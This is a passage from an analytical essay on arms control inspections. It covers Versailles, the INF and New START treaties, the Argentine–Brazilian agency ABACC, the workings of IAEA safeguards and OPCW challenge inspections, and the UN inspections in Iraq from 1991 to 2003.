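Inspectors had already shown after the First World War that they could monitor an army and an aircraft industry. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament, which included telling civil aircraft from military ones. Coe and Vaynman found that the British and French governments both thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on armies and air forces.

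But Germany had lost the war and inspected nobody in return. Britain worried that a general agreement would bring foreign inspectors into its own depleted depots. One American view was that visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out", and officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Access in return did little to reassure a government that expected to lose more from being inspected than it would gain from inspecting others.

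A sensor like the one at Votkinsk could not have solved Britain's problem, because Britain wanted to hide the size of its stocks, which inspectors would have had to count. A discreet third party might have helped by reporting only that Britain was within its limits, not how far below them it was. But the supervisory commission under discussion at Geneva in the early 1930s would have consisted of government representatives, so Britain had little reason to expect it to be discreet.

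### How American and Russian inspections ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, although the treaty had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, neither side still had the right to send inspectors. Dan Coats, the American Director of National Intelligence, explained the accusation in November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

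Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but denied that it could fly that far. It also complained that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. Only the parties sat on the treaty's commission for such disputes, so no outsider could weigh the evidence. The NATO allies did not jointly conclude that Russia had broken the treaty until December 2018, more than four years after the first accusation. The United States withdrew in August 2019. An independent inspectorate might have persuaded the allies sooner if Russia had let it examine the missile.

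The idea of trading access for access continued after the treaty ended. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, writes that Vladimir Putin proposed an exchange in October 2020. Inspectors would check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, and Russia would inspect the American launchers in Romania and Poland. Washington later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but broke off talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did.

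New START, which came into force in 2011, had a similar end. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors chose one missile and checked whether it carried the number of warheads the host had declared. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. The other eight inspections were at sites that held only non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers.

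The negotiators based several rules on what inspectors could see, or on what the host did not want them to see. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although some could carry 16 or more, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count. It banned the conversion of missile defence silos into silos for long-range missiles, which kept Russian inspectors out of the American missile defence sites. Inspectors no longer lived at the Votkinsk missile factory. Instead, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new long-range solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped American satellites track it.

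Both countries stopped the inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 but Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

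The loss of inspections soon made the United States less certain about Russian compliance. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspections were meant to reduce this kind of doubt by letting inspectors count the warheads on a few missiles chosen at short notice.

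A neutral inspectorate would have removed Putin's stated objection to American officers at Russian nuclear bases during the war. It might not have saved the inspections, because Putin also wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no binding limit on their nuclear forces and no right to inspect each other's. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. The United States did not take up the offer. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both countries saw the need for early talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), but Washington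 insisted that any new treaty include China, which refused to take part. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

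Argentina and Brazil combine mutual inspection with a joint agency. Under military rule, both had developed ways to enrich uranium at plants outside international inspection. Both had also stayed out of the NPT, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. After civilian governments returned in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

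Plants in each country report their nuclear material to a national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC. The agency's small permanent staff plans the inspections and calls up inspectors from lists that the two governments supply. Brazilians inspect the Argentine plants and Argentines inspect the Brazilian ones. Most inspectors normally work for nuclear bodies in their own country, but during an inspection they work for ABACC and send it their results. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency and addresses any irregularities.

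Each country's nationals therefore still inspect the other's plants, while a shared office sets the methods and keeps the records. This could reassure Argentina and Brazil about each other, but it could not reassure other countries as much, because two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's weapons work. Countries that exported nuclear technology increasingly wanted all of a customer's nuclear material to be under IAEA inspection before they would sell.

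In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA under which the IAEA applies safeguards to all nuclear material in both countries. The agreement took effect in 1994. The two agencies coordinate their visits to avoid duplicating work, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions, much as it does with Euratom. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

The IAEA's presence did not end disputes about access. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels, saying it needed to protect their design, and the IAEA objected that it could not see enough. The two sides agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and connections around the centrifuges but not see the centrifuges themselves.

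## How an agency wins consent: staff, money, votes and access

At Resende, Brazil and the IAEA only had to argue about the panels around the centrifuges, because an existing agreement settled who the inspectors were, what they could measure and who paid them. Governments bargain hard over such terms. Baker found that in nuclear negotiations they want effective checks, but also want to keep secrets, limit cost and disruption, avoid biased inspectors and protect their sovereignty. The IAEA and the OPCW meet these demands in different ways. A rule that makes a host more willing to admit inspectors often gives its rivals a reason to doubt the inspectors' findings.

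### A year of safeguards at a fuel plant

Most states under IAEA safeguards have signed the same standard agreement. Mayhew and colleagues write that the agency's Board of Governors set up an open-ended committee to negotiate it after the NPT came into force. It allows inspectors to use seals and cameras but restricts how often they may visit and where they may go. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

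An imaginary plant makes 300 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4 per cent uranium-235. This form of uranium, which splits most easily, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. If the plant loses a "significant quantity" of uranium, inspectors want to find out before anyone could turn it into a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

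| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

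The detection goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the agency may relax them for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors can also fall far short of them. By June 2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA 2026, Board document). At the imaginary plant, one significant quantity is 1,875 kg of the 4 per cent uranium, or about 0.6 per cent of a year's output.

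The government must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build the plant, and later fills in a questionnaire on the layout and the expected flow of uranium. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The agency then divides the plant into areas and chooses where to measure the uranium entering and leaving each one. Once the plant is running, the operator records every movement of uranium, and a national authority sends the figures to the IAEA.

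About once a year the operator stops work and counts everything. The IAEA can then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The annual balance is hardly ever zero, even when no uranium has been diverted, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The 300-tonne plant handles 12,000 kg of uranium-235 a year. The IAEA usually sets its tests to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. If the standard error of the plant's balance is 0.3 per cent of the uranium-235 it handles, or 36 kg, the alarm threshold is about 59 kg. If the state removed 75 kg, the test would detect the loss about 67 per cent of the time. At a plant twice the size with the same percentage error, the chance would fall to about 27 per cent.

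Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors seal containers they have measured so they do not have to measure the contents again at every visit, and they point cameras at places where someone might move material. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement, although the break does not prove theft. At some sites the equipment sends its data to the IAEA without an inspector present. The agency has also approved software that helps review camera images at seven sites in Canada. The agency reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems worked more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025.

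The IAEA normally gives a plant like this a week's notice of an inspection, and gives at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. A week is long enough to borrow uranium from another plant and hide a gap, so inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once. They also make random visits at short notice. For these visits, the operator keeps submitting its production figures to an electronic "mailbox". The operator cannot adjust the figures to suit an inspection because it does not know which day the inspectors will come.

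Inspectors test a sample of the stock. If the store holds 200 fuel assemblies with about 460 kg of uranium in each, the state would have to replace five of them with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. The 2001 glossary lists a 90 per cent chance of detection as "high" and a 20 per cent chance as "low". Inspectors would have to test 74 randomly chosen assemblies to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, and nine to have a 20 per cent chance.

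They also collect small amounts of uranium for analysis and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. Particles enriched well above 4 per cent would suggest that the plant had handled material it did not declare. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna and uses a network that includes laboratories in the United States, Russia and China. It regularly compares their results, so a government that disputes a finding cannot easily blame one country's scientists.

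The IAEA usually reports to the government within 60 days of an inspection. After the annual count, it sends a second statement with the verified figure for unaccounted material. Analysts then assess the country as a whole, using satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and any intelligence from other governments. The strongest annual result is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Only states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, can receive it.

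For 2024 the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of the 137 states that had both the Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The European Union (2026) reports 75 again for 2025, with 63 evaluations unfinished. Until an evaluation is finished, other governments have no answer from the IAEA on whether the state has hidden sites, though the delay is not an accusation.

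### Who hires the inspectors

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their inspectors directly, while UNSCOM borrowed many of its staff from governments. The IAEA's Director General appoints each inspector with the Board's approval. The agency then proposes the inspector to each country where he or she would work, and the country may refuse. Under the Additional Protocol, a government that does not object within three months has accepted the inspector. OPCW members have 30 days to object, and they cannot have anyone removed from an inspection team once the OPCW has notified them of the inspection.

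The right to refuse inspectors lets a government keep out someone it suspects of spying without proving it. The government can also exclude inspectors who know its programme too well, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced. The IAEA's Director General can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to the Board, but a rival may still wonder whether the host has approved only the inspectors it finds easiest to deal with. The OPCW's rule seems better on this point, because a government has to object before it knows which inspection the person will join.

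New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. Member states lend nuclear plants for much of the practical training. Experience takes much longer to acquire, and the OPCW has made it harder to keep by limiting staff to seven years of service. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that this limit already causes a brain drain.

The seven-year limit lets people of more nationalities serve and stops a small group from controlling the inspectorate for decades. But the OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, so it would lose about 14 a year even if all of them served the full seven years. If training took six months, as at the IAEA, each inspector would spend a fourteenth of their tenure in training. The limit could also weaken independence, since inspectors may depend on their own governments for their next job.

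### Who pays

Members of the IAEA pay for most of its safeguards work through compulsory, or "assessed", contributions, on a scale that the agency's General Conference sets. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million to run the agency's verification work. Another €51.3 million of verification work, about 23 per cent of the agency's planned spending on verification, is outside the regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions.

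Donors can choose which work to support, and can stop giving. An inspected government can also complain that its rivals are paying for the inspectors. According to the IAEA's accounts, voluntary cash contributions to the agency as a whole fell by 11.4 per cent in 2024, while assessed contributions rose by 2 per cent to €423.3 million.

Assessed contributions protect the agency only if members pay them. The European Union complained in May that €124.2 million was still unpaid, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025 (*EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, 2026). The agency cannot easily save that much by delaying purchases, because salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of its operating budget.

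Members can also weaken the inspectorate by holding down its budget, without singling out any inspection. The IAEA's staff had proposed raising the budget by 3.8 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices, but members held it at the 2025 figure, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union called such repeated freezes real cuts and warned that they could not continue without affecting the work, because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. It still supported the draft budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus.

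A state that declares chemical weapons also pays the OPCW for the inspectors who verify that the weapons are destroyed, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. This spares other members the expense, but makes joining more expensive for a state that has weapons to give up.

### Who votes

Inspectors at both agencies report to a council of governments. The IAEA's Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, with quotas for each region and some seats for the countries with the largest chemical industries. Both agencies therefore give extra weight to governments with a lot to inspect, which makes it easier for those governments to join.

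No member has a veto in either body, so a great power can lobby and delay but needs allies to block a decision. The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting. The OPCW Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its whole membership, to decide matters of substance.

In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Previously the staff had reported only whether someone had used them. According to Orakhelashvili (2020), Russia called the decision illegitimate, arguing that it intruded on the Security Council's powers and that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it. But the decision required only two-thirds of those voting, and it passed well above that threshold because the remaining members had abstained or stayed away. In 2023 members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first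 time and elected Ukraine, according to FDD (2024), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Moscow.

Majority voting kept the OPCW working when a consensus rule would have stopped it, but it also let Russia describe the later findings as the work of a Western majority. Requiring Russia's consent would have removed that complaint, but the staff would probably never have received the task.

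### Who sees the data

A plant's drawings and production figures can be valuable to a competitor as well as to a foreign army. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it and a procedure for suspected leaks. The Board must approve these rules and review them periodically. States increasingly send their declarations through a secure portal, which 127 of them had joined by June 2025. The IAEA claims that several layers of security guarantee the confidentiality of information sent through the portal, but this claim does not cover what inspectors remember from their visits.

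OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. The Director-General can discipline those who break them, and a special commission hears disputes between states over leaks. But the convention exempts the organisation from liability for a breach by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret could not recover the loss from the OPCW.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the inspectors' work. The IAEA sends its full annual safeguards report to the Board, and the public sees only the parts that the Board agrees to release. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported the usual partial release of the report for 2025. Mayhew and colleagues defend confidentiality early in a dispute, citing the collapse of the INF Treaty to argue that positions harden once accusations become public. Confidentiality may help the accused government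 back down, but other states then have to take the agency's word that it has resolved the problem.

### How far inspectors may go

On routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may see only the plant's records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on. The standard agreement also limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 person-days a year, where one person-day is up to eight hours' access by one inspector. Its formula gives a limit of 292 person-days for the imaginary fuel plant. These limits help an operator plan for inspections, but they also help a government that wants to hide something in the next building.

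The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site, and to other locations when the agency needs to resolve a question about the state's declaration. The IAEA must give written reasons and may not use this access to check every declaration systematically. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, while 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force. The IAEA reported that month that complementary access in Iran had led to the discovery of uranium particles at undeclared places.

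If the IAEA still lacks the information it needs, it can ask for a special inspection, which may involve more visits than normal or access to other places. The agency must first consult the state, and extra access requires the state's agreement. The Board can demand urgent action, but the inspectors cannot force their way in. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA has hardly used the procedure since.

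| Type of access | Who starts it | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (IAEA) | The agency | Agreed points and records | A week or 24 hours, with some visits unannounced |
| Complementary (IAEA) | The agency | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and elsewhere to resolve a question | 24 hours, or two hours during another visit to the site |
| Special (IAEA) | The agency, after consulting the state | Extra places or information, if the state agrees | Not fixed |
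| Challenge (OPCW) | Another member state | Any place in the suspected state | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |

Hosts can ask for managed access at the more intrusive levels. Under the Additional Protocol, they may protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, but the IAEA must still be able to establish that the place has no undeclared nuclear activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random.

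Routine inspections of enrichment plants follow a similar compromise. At plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, inspectors may enter the centrifuge hall at short notice a limited number of times a year. They can look around, measure radiation and take samples, under procedures designed to protect the technology.

### The unused challenge inspection

On paper, the OPCW has the strongest right of access in the table. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the suspected state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. Under the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never come into force,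 an inspection instead needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to great-power patrons, but under the voting rule a patron could hardly block an inspection in the Council. It would have to deter the request by threatening to cut trade with the accuser or stop cooperating with it on other matters. Pressure from patrons also does not explain why the United States never requested an inspection in Iran, which it repeatedly accused of violations in the convention's first five years.

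The accuser takes several risks. It must support its request with evidence, which may expose its sources. The accused state can then keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. With the 12 hours' notice, that gives it five days to move a small stock of weapons or clean a laboratory. The inspectors normally have only 84 hours to inspect. If they find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, and the Council may consider whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the cost. The accused may also demand an inspection in return.

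Governments have less drastic ways to raise a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubtful situation and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, request a special session of all the members. Many concerns never reach this formal process because diplomats discuss them privately. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but no government has requested one in nearly thirty years. The first request would therefore look like an exceptionally serious accusation, which gives every government another reason not to make it.

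IAEA staff can request complementary access themselves and present the visit as a technical question about a declaration, so no government has to accuse another in public. FDD (2021) points out that the OPCW's Director-General has no such power to investigate a suspicious site in a member state. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves that decision to member governments, and none has yet been willing to request an inspection.

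*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Russia would have needed 30 other votes in the Council to block it. The inspectors could have collected evidence that the bombing risked destroying, but Syria would have had days to prepare the sites. If the inspectors had found nothing, further action by the coalition would have been harder to justify.

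## The UN inspections in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had broader inspection rights than the OPCW has, and they used them for years. No government has ever asked the OPCW to use its right to inspect any place in another member state. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which gave Iraq 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the factories that made them. In an exchange of letters that May, Iraq agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any record, take samples out of the country and photograph sites from the air.

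UNSCOM dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA's Action Team dealt with the nuclear programme, and UNSCOM could choose undeclared sites for it to visit. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had the burden of proof. Inspectors would check its declarations and report to the Security Council, which would decide when to lift the economic sanctions on Iraq. Many of those involved expected the job to take about a year.

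### What Iraq declared and what it destroyed in secret

Inspectors had most of the weapons destroyed within three years. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) records that between 1991 and 1994 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 22,000 filled chemical munitions, more than 16,000 empty ones, 690 tons of chemical agents and over 3,000 tons of ingredients. At Muthanna, the centre of the old chemical weapons programme, Iraq burned mustard agent in an incinerator built from the programme's own equipment. Iraq also destroyed the 48 long-range missiles it had declared.

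Iraq itself had declared nearly all of these weapons, as Hans Blix pointed out in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003). Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the IAEA until 1997 and later led UNMOVIC. Searches after the early years turned up equipment and records but hardly any weapons. In 1997, for instance, inspectors identified 325 pieces of production equipment and 275 tons of ingredients that Iraq had kept from its chemical programme.

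Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret, which Resolution 687 did not allow. In 1992 it admitted destroying 85 missiles that it had never declared. Inspectors dug up the fragments and compared their serial numbers with the supplier's records. By 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. This method could not work for liquids, or for weapons that Iraq had made itself, because Iraq said it had destroyed the paperwork too. If Iraq claimed to have poured away a tank of nerve agent, inspectors often could not tell whether this was true.

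The Action Team had an easier task. It removed all the known nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA reported in February 1999 that it had found no sign that Iraq still had a meaningful amount of such material or could produce much of it. The IAEA added that it could not be absolutely certain, because Iraq might have hidden material or equipment.

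### The biological programme and a defector

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. Its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, was in the desert south-west of Baghdad, and Iraq had built it without foreign contractors to keep it secret. Inspectors first went there that September. They noticed bunkers, air defences around the perimeter and a weak commercial case for the protein that Iraq said it planned to make. But the one national laboratory that tested their samples found nothing. Inspectors also assumed that nobody would produce dangerous germs in a building with so little protection against leaks.

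None of the places that governments had named to the inspectors as biological weapons sites turned out to be one, and the governments' lists omitted Al Hakam and two other production sites. The inspectors made progress by studying Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq could not account for all of it and, when pressed, admitted in July 1995 that Al Hakam had made biological agents in bulk.

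The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to reveal a large cache of documents at a chicken farm and to admit that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq had already admitted to producing the agents in bulk before he fled, although Coe and Vaynman credit the defection with exposing the programme.

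Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. But inspectors had just learned how much Iraq had concealed for four years, and from then on they questioned almost everything it told them.

### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

UNSCOM sent its first team to Iraq in June 1991, two months after the Security Council passed the resolution. It could start so quickly because governments lent it staff and equipment that the UN did not have. Few people had experience producing biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and most of them worked for a handful of governments. In 1998 UNSCOM's New York office had just over 60 staff, and governments had provided more than 40 of them. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours. Two governments shared satellite and aerial pictures that helped inspectors spot Iraqi crews moving weapons parts.

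UNSCOM also had no regular budget, so its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. This changed in 1996, when Iraq accepted a scheme to sell oil under UN control and UNSCOM began to receive 0.8 per cent of the proceeds.

Iraq complained that a few governments controlled UNSCOM and used it to collect intelligence. UNMOVIC acknowledged that UNSCOM sometimes found it hard to show that borrowed staff answered only to the commission. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a "strong perception" that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM's independence.

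The handling of samples gave Iraq another reason to object. UNSCOM sent them to national laboratories, sometimes to only one, and gave none to Iraq. It usually kept no reference sample either, so when Iraq disputed a result, a neutral laboratory often had nothing to retest.

### The palaces, the bombing and the spying disclosures

After 1995, UNSCOM put more effort into finding out how Iraq hid things. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, described this as a push to uncover a "concealment mechanism" run by Saddam's security forces. One of these forces, the Special Security Organization, was also responsible for protecting him. Inspectors wanted to enter its offices and Saddam's palaces to look for hidden records.

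In late 1997 Iraq temporarily barred American inspectors and refused access to presidential sites. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and agreed that diplomats would accompany the inspectors to these sites. But Iraq stopped cooperating again later that year. In *Saddam's Trap*, published that December, the former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter (1998) described plans for surprise visits to "sensitive sites", which inspectors believed held documents and other material on illegal weapons.

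UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported on 15 December that Iraq was not cooperating fully, and withdrew his staff. The United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December. Iraq did not readmit weapons inspectors under the Security Council's mandate for almost four years.

In January 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to plant spying devices in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. These disclosures showed that Iraq's complaints about spying had some basis, but they gave no reason to doubt UNSCOM's missile count, which rested on serial numbers. A panel set up by the Security Council recommended replacing UNSCOM with a fully independent organisation.

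### What UNMOVIC changed

Resolution 1284 created UNMOVIC in December 1999. Its two accounts of the Iraq inspections describe these differences from UNSCOM:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | Nearly all employed by the UN, with a reserve list of inspectors from more than 50 countries |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of oil sales | A share of oil sales from the start |
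| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Intelligence from governments | Selected staff dealt with national agencies | Only the chairman and one office received it, and UNMOVIC sent none back |
| Samples | National laboratories, sometimes only one, and no share for Iraq | At least two laboratories from a network of 11, and a share for Iraq |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, and on the job for others | Several weeks for everyone |

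These changes had drawbacks. A government that hears nothing back about its tips has less reason to send more, and UNMOVIC accepts that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing tips. UNMOVIC also kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. It had separated planning inspections from analyzing results, and the two divisions competed for the same few experts.

The Washington Institute complained that the new rules did more to supervise UNMOVIC's chairman than to control Iraq. It correctly predicted that UNMOVIC could succeed only with political support in the Security Council.

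Iraq still had to prove that it had nothing left, which is nearly impossible for a government that has destroyed its own records. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) proposed that the Council instead judge whether Iraq still had a working weapons capability, without requiring it to account for every item. The Council did not adopt this proposal.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

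Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as American forces were gathering in the Gulf. The inspections ran from 27 November to 17 March 2003, and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals.

| Inspectors | Inspections | Sites | Sites inspected for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

In a report on the first three months, the United Nations (2003) said that UNMOVIC had given no notice of any inspection and that Iraq had provided prompt access in virtually every case. The sites included presidential ones, and inspectors saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew when they were coming. Iraq was less cooperative about interviews with its scientists, and UNMOVIC obtained 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested.

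The inspectors found a few undeclared empty chemical warheads, which Iraq had apparently made before 1990. They also established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq had declared 97 of these missiles. By 17 March UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 72, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003).

Iraq had begun developing the Al Samoud 2 missile in 2001, when no UN inspectors were in the country. Its body was 760 millimetres wide, although UNSCOM had set a limit of 600 millimetres for an earlier missile to restrict its range. Iraq had never formally accepted such limits, but it had not produced missiles that exceeded them while UNSCOM was in the country. UNMOVIC considered this evidence that inspections deterred cheating. As a UN inspection agency itself, UNMOVIC had an interest in that conclusion, but the timing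 supports it.

The Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA told the Security Council several times in early 2003 that it had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq also dug up remains of the biological bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991. Together with earlier finds, these remains accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs.

In his last briefing to the Council, in June 2003, Blix said that the inspectors had found no evidence of continuing weapons programmes but that long lists of items remained unaccounted for. He warned against assuming that these items existed, though he never told the Council that Iraq had no weapons. UNMOVIC had set out the open questions in a 173-page working document, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), two weeks before the invasion.

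Readers could draw very different conclusions from this record. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) opened with the absence of evidence. In its account of Blix's final report, the US government news service USINFO (2003) gave more space to questions the inspectors had not settled, such as how much anthrax Iraq had made and whether it had destroyed all of it.

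### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Many American officials took Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who studied captured Iraqi records, argues that by the late 1990s Iraq was mainly protecting Saddam. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and inspectors wanted access to the people and buildings that kept him safe. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the government.

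Coe and Vaynman use Koblentz's evidence to illustrate the transparency–security trade-off. The United States could be sure that Iraq had disarmed only if inspectors entered the palaces and questioned the security services, but the same access could have helped the United States organise a coup. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the war would not have happened.

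*Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, offers another interpretation. Drawing on Saddam's interrogations by the FBI, it argues that he was bluffing, and wanted Iran and other enemies to think he might still have the weapons so that they would be deterred. Saddam did tell an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. But that remark also fits Koblentz's argument, since a leader may fear what inspectors will reveal about his defences without pretending to have forbidden weapons.

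The pattern of obstruction supports Koblentz's explanation. A government that wanted to look armed could have blocked inspectors at factories and ammunition depots, but Iraq mostly blocked them around Saddam and his guards. Iraq also insisted in public that it had disarmed, which is hard to reconcile with trying to deter Iran.

Koblentz's explanation fits some years better than others. Until 1995 Iraq was hiding a real biological programme, and it still had undeclared chemical equipment in 1997. UNMOVIC lists several other possible motives without saying which mattered most. They include saving valuable machinery, protecting foreign suppliers and keeping the option to restart some programmes.

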